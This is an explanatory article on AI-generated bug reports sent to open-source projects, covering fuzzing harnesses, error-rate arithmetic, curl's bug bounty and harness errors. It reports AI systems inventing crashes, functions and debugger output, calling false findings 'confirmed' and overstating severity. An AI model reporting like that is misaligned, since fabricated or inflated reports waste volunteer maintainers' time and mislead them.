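# AI-generated bug reports to open-source projects: false positives, wrong root causes and responsible disclosure

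## How an automated search for bugs becomes a report

An AI-generated bug report is a message to a software project's maintainers describing a fault that an AI system found in the project's code. Open-source projects receive many of these reports because anyone can read their code and search it with an AI system. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic alone, the company that makes the Claude models, had disclosed 5,087 security faults to 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026).

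Much open-source code takes the form of libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other programs call, for instance to decode pictures or open network connections. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes modern software as some custom code on top of a dozen or more such components. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer library with many billions of installations, so a fault in curl ends up in a great many products. Maintainers decide what changes in the original project, which developers call "upstream", and many of them are volunteers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported a warning that AI coding tools add review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding.

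### Vulnerabilities, severity and disclosure

A bug is any fault in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm someone, under the project's stated assumptions about how people will use its code. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and each entry has a number. The organisations that assign the numbers, some of which are open-source projects, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under these rules, a fault should not count as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker access or making a service less available.

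A CVE number shows that somebody accepted a report, but it does not prove that the report was right. According to the CVE Program, an organisation that cannot decide whether a bug is a vulnerability after an honest effort should assign a number anyway. Anyone who disagrees may dispute the entry, and the organisation can withdraw it if it later finds that no vulnerability exists.

Severity scores run from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, gives the current bands: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. NIST adds that the score does not measure risk. A critical flaw may hardly matter to a product that never calls the faulty function. When a maintainer withholds details, the database's staff assume the worst and score the flaw higher, and a vulnerability published with no details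 gets a 10.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period, by convention about 90 days. Many people still call this "responsible disclosure". *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the US coordination centre CERT/CC, advises against that name because people disagree about what is responsible. Software makers call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders call it irresponsible to patch slowly.

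### Two routes to a report

The older method is fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A library can't run on its own, so somebody must first write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* that a harness must turn raw bytes into arguments of the right type, call the functions in a meaningful order, handle errors without crashing, and release the memory it allocated.

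Experts used to write harnesses by hand, and language models now write them too. In *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several model-driven agents start with only a library's source code. They build the library, prepare sample inputs, write a harness and run the fuzzer. If nothing crashes, one agent looks up which parts of the code the inputs never reached, and another revises the harness to reach them. If something crashes, an agent triages the crash. If it judges that the harness misused the library, the harness goes back for correction. If it judges that the library is at fault, the system keeps the crash as a bug report. No person takes part, and the model fees averaged $3.17 per library.

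The evidence for a crash usually comes from a sanitizer. Programs in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory they own, often with no visible effect at the time. A sanitizer is a tool built into the test program that stops it when this happens and prints a trace. The common one is AddressSanitizer, from the compiler project LLVM. It typically makes a program run at half speed, and it exits at the first error. LLVM's documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, tells users not to expect false positives, apart from one optional family of checks. But the trace shows only that some line of code misused memory, not whose mistake led to it.

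In the newer approach, a model reads the code and argues that a flaw exists. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The model works in an isolated environment that contains a project and its source code. It guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats this as needed. It then either concludes that there is no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce one. Different copies of the model start from different files to reduce duplicates. Finally, the same model filters out false or trivial reports. Other systems may stop after reading the code, in which case the report is based only on reasoning and not on an observed failure.

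Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that purely model-driven scanners often have a high rate of false positives, while OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, has found tens of thousands of bugs at a "near-zero false positive rate". But OSS-Fuzz runs on handwritten harnesses, according to Sheng and colleagues, so its record is a poor guide to crashes from model-written ones. Model-driven searches can also use a sanitizer. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. They credit the sanitizer, which they say can "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Whether anyone ran the code, and through what entry point, probably matters more than whether the search began with a fuzzer or a model.

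### One crash, from trace to report

Take an invented library, tinypic, that loads pictures and crops them. A model has written a harness that loads a picture from the fuzzer's bytes and then crops it. After an hour the program stops, and the sanitizer prints a trace, shortened here:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
READ of size 4
    #0 copy_row    rows.c:88
    #1 tp_crop     crop.c:41
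    #2 harness     harness.c:27
0 bytes after 1200-byte region
allocated by:
    #0 tp_load     load.c:63
    #1 harness     harness.c:22
```

The program tried to read four bytes, or one pixel, just past the end of a 1,200-byte block, which has room for a picture 20 pixels wide and 15 high. The numbered lines list the calls, latest first. The harness called `tp_crop`, which called `copy_row`, where the read took place. The lower part shows where the block was allocated.

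By the end of the run, the fuzzer has saved 212 inputs that crash the program. Grouping them by the top lines of their stack traces leaves three distinct crashes. These are candidates, findings that an automated system has labelled as bugs but nobody has checked. A tool trims one of the crashing inputs to 31 bytes to make a reproducer, an input that triggers the failure again. A guide for developers from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) lists the steps in much the same order: deduplicate, validate, triage, fix, and then report.

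A model then gets the trace and the source code and writes the report. According to the report, `copy_row` copies a row of pixels without checking that the row lies inside the picture, so an attacker who supplies a crafted picture can read the memory of any program that uses tinypic. The report rates the severity as high (7.5) and suggests adding a check to `copy_row`.

The report takes only the line number and the chain of calls from the sanitizer's trace. The model inferred the cause, the attacker and the score from the source code, but the report presents them in the same confident tone as the line number.

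### The five claims in a vulnerability report

A maintainer who accepts the tinypic report as written accepts five separate claims. Each can be false while the ones before it are true.

1. The failure happens. Here anyone can run the reproducer and see. A report that came from reading alone may describe a crash that nobody can produce.
2. The library is at fault. Perhaps the manual tells callers to keep the crop area inside the picture, and the harness passes random numbers. Then the harness broke the rule and tinypic works as intended.
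3. The stated cause is right. Suppose there is no such rule, and `tp_crop` does compare the crop area with the picture's height, but `tp_load` has recorded a height of 16 for a picture of 15 rows. The mistake is in `load.c`. A check in `copy_row` would stop this crash and leave every other function to work with the wrong height.
4. An attacker can reach it. The wrong height may arise only in a format that tinypic uses for its own temporary files, which no outsider ever supplies.
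5. The severity is as stated. If the stray pixel never leaves the program, an attacker might at most make it crash, and a score in the high band would be hard to defend.

The claims also need different kinds of checks. A computer can test the first in seconds. The second requires knowledge of the library's rules, some of them unwritten, and the third takes debugging. Reach and severity depend on how other people deploy the software, which the source code may not show. Stenberg, who receives such reports at curl, considers AI great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". Severity can be wrong even when the rest of a finding is correct. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers 27 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, of which 14 had the wrong severity, 13 of them too high.

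### How error is counted

Published error figures are hard to compare, first of all because people count different things. If the tinypic report is entirely correct and the other two candidates are harness errors that account for 190 of the 212 crashes, the same search has a false positive rate of 90% by raw crashes, 67% by candidates and 0% by reports sent. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The quality of those 99 reports is little evidence of how many of the raw findings were false. Even the meaning of "candidate" varies. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) applies it to every distinct crash or hypothesis before any triage, which includes far more than findings that a system has already labelled as bugs.

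The figure also depends on whether the researchers, reviewers they hire, or the maintainers judge the candidates. FuzzAgent produced 128 candidates, and Lyu and colleagues count 102 of them (80%) as new library bugs. Maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of those (70% of the candidates), so only the researchers have judged the other 12 to be new bugs.

In Anthropic's early results, the error rate depends heavily on what reviewers are asked to judge. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these 6,202 and found 1,587 valid, so 9% were false. They agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094, so 38% failed this stricter test. Neither percentage covers the 16,817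 findings that the model rated lower.

False-positive rates are also hard to measure when maintainers do not answer. Sheng and colleagues sent 42 bug reports, of which maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected 2 and left 11 undecided. Their reported false-positive rate of 4.8% (2 of 42) counts the undecided reports as correct. The rate is 6.5% among the 31 decided reports, and would be 31% of all 42 if maintainers rejected the remaining 11.

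Sheng and colleagues, like many papers, use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of reported findings that are false. In statistics, the term means the fraction of sound places in the code that a detector wrongly flags. Researchers seldom know that fraction for real software because nobody has a list of all the sound places. Maintainers often track a third figure, the confirmation rate, which is the fraction of incoming reports that they accept as vulnerabilities. A report of a real bug with no security impact lowers the confirmation rate, although someone counting bugs would not call it a false positive.

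The difference between rate and share can be very large. Suppose a program has 1,000 suspicious places, of which 20 are real bugs. A detector flags 90% of the real bugs and 5% of the rest. It finds 18 of the 20 bugs, and it also flags 49 of the 980 sound places. Of its 67 reports, 18 are right, or 27%. The false-positive rate is 5% and the false-positive share is 73%, for the same detector on the same code. In general, if a fraction p of the places are bugs, and the detector flags a fraction s of the bugs and f of the rest, the fraction of correct reports is

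ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When bugs are rare, p is small and the second term in the denominator dominates. If 200 of the 1,000 places had bugs, 82% of the same detector's reports would be correct. With only 20 bugs, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of its reports to be correct. A tool can therefore perform very well on a test set full of known bugs and still produce mostly false reports about a well-maintained library.

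In theory, a second check makes the reports much more reliable. If a separate step with the same accuracy re-examines the 67 findings, about 16 true and 2 or 3 false ones remain, so 87% of the reports are now right, though the two steps together miss about four of the 20 bugs. This calculation assumes that the second step makes its mistakes independently of the first, but a model that checks its own argument may well repeat the misreading that produced it. OpenSSF also recommends separating finding bugs from validating them, for a different reason, which is that an AI agent doing both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities.

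## Reports of bugs that do not exist

A fabricated report describes a failure that never happened and backs it with invented evidence, such as a function that is not in the program or output from a test that nobody ran. Maintainers usually call these reports "AI slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg uses the phrase only for wrong or misleading content, though some people use it for anything that involved an AI. He does not apply it to the wordy but mostly accurate reports that curl now receives.

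"Fabricated" describes the evidence, not the sender's intentions. A model can invent a crash without the sender knowing, and Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that many senders seem to think they are helping.

In an honest mistake, the code exists and behaves much as the report describes. In May 2026 somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl for the project, and the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that curl's security team rejected three of them as false positives because curl's documentation already covers those shortcomings. A test run would not have exposed these three mistakes, since curl does behave that way, but it would expose almost any fabrication before the report was sent.

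### A fabricated report, piece by piece

Stenberg keeps a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries in November 2025. All of them came through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report vulnerabilities and many projects pay for valid reports. A user called evilginx submitted one of them, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), on 4 May 2025. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, sends many streams of data over one connection. According to evilginx, a malicious server could declare that two streams depend on each other, which would make curl corrupt its own memory and perhaps let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

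The text is laid out like a professional security test, with numbered parts. It contains instructions for modifying a real server program, a script to start the attack, and a session in a debugger (a tool that shows what a program was doing when it stopped). The session shows a crash inside a named function. One of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values in use, contains the letter A eight times, a common sign that an attacker's filler text has overwritten memory. The text then gives a rule for network monitoring software, advice on fixing the flaw, and a risk rating of "High".

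In a talk described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg discussed a bug report that cited a function that does not exist in curl and included a fake debugger session. In slides from October 2026, he discusses what appears to be the same report and adds that the crash does not happen and that the register contents were also made up.

In hindsight, the text has some giveaways. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it is a prediction of what a debugger would print, not a record of real output. The modification to the server has the version identifiers 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, but genuine identifiers have no visible pattern. Nobody filled in the "Prepared by" line. But a maintainer who opens a report of remote code execution looks for the flaw first and at the formatting later, if at all. A post about this report, *Why does the #AISlop problem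 exist at #hackerone*, describes it as convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert, but vague about how to reproduce the crash. Stenberg said that he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and wasted far too much time on this one before the project closed it as "not applicable".

Stenberg then changed the rules, in an announcement that the developer Simon Willison quotes. Everyone who submitted a report now had to say whether an AI had found the problem or written the text, and the project would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

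### Why refuting a report takes longer than producing it

In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg says people make these reports by asking ChatGPT to point out the security problem in curl, make it sound horrible and write at least 400 lines, which takes a minute or two. Before language models, a sender had to spend hours finding and checking a problem, so senders and maintainers did roughly equal amounts of work.

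Checking reports has not become any faster. curl's security team had seven members in mid-2025, and each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, or 12 to 96 hours of work. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others might have three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could use up all of that time.

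Part of the reason is that one failing input proves an overflow exists, but to show that there is none, a maintainer has to check every path by which data can reach the line in question. If the report includes a reproducer that does not trigger the bug, the maintainer still has to rule out that it needs another version of curl, another operating system, or an option the sender forgot to mention. Even if the report mentions a function that is not in curl's code, the maintainer has to check whether it belongs to one of the libraries that curl uses.

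Two early cases in Stenberg (2024), *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, show how presentation affects the time it takes to reject a false report. In autumn 2023 a user reported that details of an unpublished curl vulnerability had leaked onto the internet, and mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The chatbot had mixed up details of older flaws. Stenberg knew where the text came from, so he could close the report quickly. The second report, from 28 December 2023, claimed a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. It was written in good English and included a proposed fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in about 20 minutes, could not find the overflow, and asked where it was. The replies contained more invented details, and he did not close the report until that afternoon.

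A maintainer can't easily rely on a model that reads only the text of a report to filter out invalid ones. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of which reviewers had rejected, and tested how well models could tell valid reports from invalid ones by their text. GPT-5 correctly classified 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, while accepting every report would have been right 86% of the time. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that the researchers trained on this task, did better overall but still identified only 43% of the invalid reports.

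Such a filter would have helped curl little in 2025, when about 5 reports in 100 were genuine. With GPT-5's figures, it would reject 26 of the 95 bad reports and let 69 through, and only about 6% of the remaining reports would be genuine. GPT-5 is now an old model, and it could not search the source code or run a reproducer. A current model that could do both would probably recognise an invented function at once. A filter could also reject a report of a real vulnerability. A Mozilla representative gave this risk as the reason its Firefox reviewers did not use AI to filter reports, according to the 2025 press article *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*.

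### The curl bug bounty, 2019 to January 2026

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and rewards eventually ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Stenberg's figures, most reports were wrong from the time the bounty opened.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
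| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
| April 2019 to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| January to early July 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| All of 2025 | more than double the earlier yearly rate | under 5% |

In the early years, bad reports were not a great burden. People searched the code for suspicious patterns or ran a simple scanner, then sent whatever they found in the hope of a reward. Stenberg compares these reports to the most stupid kind of spam email, which is quick to spot and delete.

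Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several Python projects, was among the first to warn publicly that this was changing. In December 2024, *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024) blamed the trend on language models, spurious scanner results and senders' lack of critical thinking. The new reports looked legitimate at first glance, so maintainers had to spend time refuting them. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* relays Larson's advice to treat low-quality reports from language models as if they were malicious. Larson also linked these reports to maintainer burnout. The trade press took up the warning, for example in Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024). A later post, *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, complains instead that AI-written reports are far too long, whether or not the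 vulnerability is genuine.

By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports to curl were AI slop. At two reports a week, that is roughly 11 fabricated reports and 3 genuine vulnerabilities in half a year. Numbers this small are noisy, but outright fabrication cannot account for the whole fall in the share of genuine reports from 15% to 5%. Without the fabricated reports, 5 out of every 80 would have been genuine, which is still only about 6%.

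The other three quarters of the reports were neither slop nor vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many of these senders and that they hid it better. He also suggests that researchers may have found the easy bugs during the first five years, which would lower the share of genuine reports even if nobody had used AI. The share also falls if the number of reports rises while the number of real flaws among them stays the same. Twice as many reports would reduce a rate of 15% to 7.5%.

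The project tried several remedies before it gave up on the bounty. Asking reporters about AI use worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat, but not enough. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it because international payments are a burden and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

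curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In a notice that TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, the project blamed the money, which gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It also left HackerOne and asked people to report vulnerabilities through GitHub, the site that hosts its code.

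### What happened when curl stopped paying

On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he reported that fewer reports were coming in, but that the first slop had already reached the new inbox, which offered no rewards. GitHub's reporting system lacked features that the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, therefore announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. By mid-March, according to *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, no sender had mentioned the missing reward, and the amount of slop "*may* have dropped".

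By 22 April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them involved AI, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. In October he confirmed that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since the spring.

Stenberg had suspected that money was a large part of the problem, and some of the evidence fits. Senders tended to label every report critical, which he attributed to the $10,000 on offer. According to the post about the HTTP/3 report, some projects also seem to have paid bounties for similar fabrications. If so, sending them could earn money even if most attempts failed.

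But payment does not explain why reports to curl increased more than reports to other projects. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that also paid. Over four quarters, reports to curl rose sharply, while there was no meaningful increase for programmes such as Ruby, Node and Rails. The comparison covers the number of reports and not their quality, and Stenberg has no firm explanation for the difference. After his talk in February 2026, a member of the audience described a 600% increase in such reports to a project that had never offered a bounty. When curl stopped paying, reports decreased for a few weeks and then came in faster than ever. Money probably attracted some of the careless senders, but finding a vulnerability in curl is also an achievement for a security researcher, and evidently many people will send reports without being paid.

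Improvements in AI models fit the timing more closely. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said that the world had "switched" from slop to real reports a month earlier, and that this was true of all open-source projects (quoted on 3 April in Willison, 2026). When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April, people from more than two dozen projects, including Python, git and Firefox, said they saw the same trend as curl. The poll was informal, but curl's decision about its own bounty can hardly have changed the reports that other projects received.

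Access to source code and a compiler is a plausible reason for AI tools to report fewer nonexistent bugs. A chatbot that answers from memory has to guess which functions a program contains, while an agent with this access can find out within seconds that a function is missing or that a crash does not occur. Stenberg notes that AI-made reports now often include good reproducers, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work.

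Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, found an improvement across many more projects. They used two language models to classify 120,918 public bug reports to 101 projects from January 2024 to September 2026, and people settled the disagreements. AI had played a part in 3,000 of the reports. Of those that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, after adjusting for differences between projects and in the role AI had played.

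This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers leave the doubtful reports open, the decided ones will make the full set look better than it is. The reports also came from public trackers, and most concerned problems people had encountered while using the software. curl's bounty attracted private claims of vulnerabilities, which people are more tempted to exaggerate.

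Results also depend on who uses the models. While curl was still receiving many fabricated reports, its own developers used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that fuzzing, code analysers and audits had missed. The AI tools of 2025 could therefore find real bugs in curl if a competent person discarded their mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the failure had 2.25 times the odds of being judged valid, while AI help with writing the text made no significant difference. AI-generated reproducers still need checking, since maintainers rejected 24% of them and only 5% of other reproducers.

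Reporters rarely mention which tools they used, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change at curl came from new senders and how much from existing senders using better tools. curl also stopped paying for reports within weeks of the tools improving. Because other projects saw the change at the same time, better tools are more likely to be the main cause, with the end of payment contributing.

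### Google's freeze and the meaning of "invalid"

Google's experience seems to contradict this. Since 2022 its reward programme for open-source software has paid for reports of vulnerabilities in projects that Google releases, such as the Go programming language. In March 2026 the team complained that many AI-generated submissions included hallucinations about how to trigger a vulnerability or described bugs with little security impact, and it began to demand better proof (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). This evidently wasn't enough, because Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the programme from 1 October (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

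Google attributed the pause to a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not ...", but gave no figures. The pause does not affect reports from before October, and researchers may still be able to report some flaws through Google's programme for its cloud products. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, also paused new submissions because of the number of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

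Matteo Collina, who maintains Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside the browser, still spends much of the week on false reports. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), from the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, Collina describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written. Some have a competent person behind them, but in other cases Collina is just talking to a bot. Collina works through each report with an AI agent, repeatedly challenging the agent's conclusions until it produces a long rebuttal or, more rarely, Collina is convinced that the vulnerability is real. Collina now pushes back much harder after accepting some reports that deserved more resistance.

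Most of the reports Collina describes are not fabricated. They usually describe behaviour that may be real but lies outside the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and which misuse it tries to protect against. Collina calls such a report a false positive, while Stenberg would call it accurate but say the behaviour is not a vulnerability.

Google's phrase is just as broad. Before 2024, when fabrication was rare, 351 of 415 reports to curl were not vulnerabilities, so the vast majority were already invalid by Google's standard. The vast majority were still invalid in April 2026, when curl was confirming only about 15 or 16% of reports, yet Stenberg declared the slop problem over that month. Google's rules cover flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, so a real bug that only makes a program crash might not qualify. The criteria also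 vary with the project's importance, and an older version of the rules puts experimental and sample code in the lowest tier.

A high share of the reports Google received could therefore have been invalid even if few were fabricated. The complaint in March shows that Google received some invented triggers, but it mentions them together with real bugs of little importance, and nobody outside Google knows the proportions. If senders met the demand for better proof and their reports were still invalid, the trouble in October was mostly with scope and impact, but if they ignored it, fabrication may still have been common in a programme that paid.

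Research on rejected reports uses similarly broad categories. Zheng and colleagues count a report as invalid if it is spam, concerns somebody else's software, or describes a real flaw with too little impact. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating fabrication, because they recorded why maintainers rejected a report. Incorrect technical claims were about 14 percentage points more common among rejected reports of AI-discovered bugs than among rejected reports without known AI involvement. This category includes both invented functions and honest misreadings of real ones, and some fabrications may count as unreproducible instead.

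## Harness errors mistaken for library bugs

Running the reproducer exposes most fabricated reports, but it doesn't catch harness errors, because the crash they cause is real and anyone can reproduce it.

A harness error is a mistake in the harness that makes the test program fail even though the library works as specified. A crash is a harness error if no program that follows the library's rules could cause the same failure. Otherwise, the library has a bug, even if the harness also contains mistakes.

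Usually the harness has broken one of the library's rules for callers, for example by using an object after releasing it. But a harness can also damage its own memory before it calls the library, or test for the wrong result. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harness that tested for the wrong result in libyaml, a library that reads the YAML data format. The fuzzer recorded 141 crashes, all from one assertion in the harness, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. After consulting the YAML specification and ChatGPT, the researchers concluded that the condition need not hold for one of YAML's ways of writing text, so libyaml had behaved correctly.

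### A picture in the wrong format

Lyu and colleagues analyze a harder case, simplified from a real crash in libaom, a library that Chromium and other programs use for AV1 video. An earlier system, PromeFuzz, used a language model to judge the crash, and the model wrongly classified it as a library bug.

libaom stores a picture in three blocks of memory called planes, one for brightness and two for colour. In the I420 format, the colour planes have half the picture's width and half its height, so each needs a quarter of the memory of the brightness plane. In the I444 format, all three planes have the full size.

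The harness uses the fuzzer's bytes to choose one of these formats and to set the width and height. It then allocates the planes, always in the sizes for I420, and passes the picture to `aom_codec_encode`, libaom's public encoding function. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with one byte per value, it allocates 4,096 bytes for the brightness plane and 1,024 for each colour plane. This is correct for I420, but an I444 picture needs 4,096 bytes in each colour plane, so the encoder reads past the end of the 1,024 allocated.

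AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports a heap buffer overflow. Six libaom functions lie between the harness and the failed copy in the stack trace, so the crash looks like a miscalculated size deep inside the encoder. The trace lists only functions that were still running when the program stopped, so it doesn't show the allocation of the planes, which the harness had finished long before. A full sanitizer report also shows where the block was allocated. In this case the harness allocated it, but a correct harness would have done so too, because the caller has to supply the picture.

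The harness's source code also looks correct. It calls a public function with arguments of the right types, and its plane sizes are correct for one of the two formats. Whether they were wrong in the crashing run depends on a value chosen by the fuzzer that appears in neither the source code nor the trace.

The harness broke the rule that planes must have the sizes prescribed by the declared format. PromeFuzz had given its model an accurate summary of the rules for `aom_codec_encode`, for example that timestamps must increase and that the encoder must support the picture's format. The harness had followed every rule in that summary. The rule about plane sizes is part of the image format definition, which isn't included in the documentation of any function in the trace.

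Lyu and colleagues' system, FuzzAgent, therefore starts with the values in memory. It repeats the crash in a debugger and inspects the chosen format, the recorded details of the planes and the position of the failed read. Once its model has identified the format as I444, it can look up what I444 requires. It marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and gathers more evidence until it has enough to support a verdict.

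A reporter relying on the trace alone would probably have asked libaom's maintainers to add a bounds check to the copying function. But a C pointer doesn't record the size of the memory block it points to, so the encoder has to rely on the format the caller declares.

### Four conditions for a sound harness

FuzzAgent checks the harness for mistakes after a crash, while QuartetFuzz, a system by Sheng and colleagues, tries to find them before fuzzing starts. QuartetFuzz is meant to accept a harness only if the harness's logic is correct and it uses the library's functions as required, respects the public interface, and enters the library at a relevant point.

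To define correct logic, they consider a whole series of inputs b₁, …, b_N, because a fuzzer runs the harness on one input after another in the same process and a mistake can carry over. Let T(bᵢ) be the list of library calls, with their exact arguments, that the harness H makes on input bᵢ. Now imagine replaying each list in a fresh process without the harness. The condition is that, for every series b,

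(∀i: ¬crash(replay of T(bᵢ))) ⇒ ¬crash(H(b)).

Under this condition, the harness must not crash on the series if none of the replays crashes. Suppose the harness for tinypic, the invented picture library, first copies the fuzzer's bytes into a 64-byte block. A 100-byte input overflows that block and crashes the harness before it has called tinypic. The list of calls is empty, and replaying an empty list cannot crash anything, so the harness fails the condition.

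Memory leaks, where a program never releases memory it has finished with, count only on the right side of the formula. If they also counted on the left, a harness that failed to release a picture would leak in the replay too, and the formula could never classify the leak as a harness error.

Some faulty harnesses never crash. An existing harness for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, treated the location of a pointer as the fuzzer's data. It ran, but it tested very little of what it should have. After a one-character correction, the fuzzer reached 29 times as much HarfBuzz code. The formula alone would probably not catch this mistake, because it only covers crashes. Sheng and colleagues therefore add eight practical checks on a harness's logic, including whether the fuzzer's bytes reach the function under test.

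The condition for correct use of the library concerns the calls themselves. For each function f, let L(f) be the set of call sequences that the library permits around f, and let T(bᵢ)|f be the harness's list of calls after removing everything unrelated to f. The condition is

T(bᵢ)|f ∈ L(f)

for every input bᵢ and every library function f that the harness calls. If tinypic requires callers to load a picture, crop it and then release it, a harness that releases the picture before cropping it fails, whether or not anything crashes.

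The paper's example is an existing harness for cairo, a drawing library. The harness called two functions that work only for PDF documents, but it was drawing an ordinary image. The calls put cairo into an error state, so the next drawing command returned immediately and the fuzzer never reached the code that the harness was supposed to test. The libaom harness would also fail this condition, because one of the eight further practical checks that apply here is whether the harness constructs each argument properly.

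A harness respects a library's public interface if correct calls to public functions alone could cause each of its crashes at the same line. Libraries often check data once, in a public function, and their internal functions rely on that check. A harness that calls an internal function directly bypasses the check, so it may cause a crash that no real program could.

The entry point is relevant only if the function that receives the fuzzer's bytes leads to both the code under test and operations that can damage memory. A harness that fails this condition wastes computing time but does not by itself produce false bug reports.

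Nobody can verify all this for every possible input, so QuartetFuzz uses approximations. One agent studies the library's declarations, tests, examples and calling code. To keep it from inventing rules, it is required to cite a file and line for each rule it writes down. Another agent writes the harness, chooses the checks that the harness seems most likely to fail, and constructs an input to make it fail each one. A debugger shows whether the input reached the intended function, and sanitizers show whether memory was misused. After a crash, the model decides whether to correct the harness or keep the crash as a library bug.

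A harness that follows a library's rules can also uncover bugs. One rule the agent wrote down for ICU, a library for international text, was that callers must delete the object they receive. The resulting harness did so and exposed a memory bug in ICU's own clean-up code. The maintainers have fixed the bug.

### How many crashes come from the harness

In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often their system HarnessAgent, which has lighter checks, makes mistakes. HarnessAgent can write a harness for any function, public or internal. A model chose the functions most important for security in 11 C and C++ libraries, up to 300 per library. HarnessAgent wrote working harnesses for 1,854 of them, and each ran for an hour.

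Of the 58 crashes, 15 were real bugs and 43 (74%) were false. The share of false crashes varied widely by library. In liblouis, which translates text into Braille, one of five crashes was false. In libtiff, which handles TIFF images, 11 of 12 were false, and in libpcap, which captures network traffic, all nine were false.

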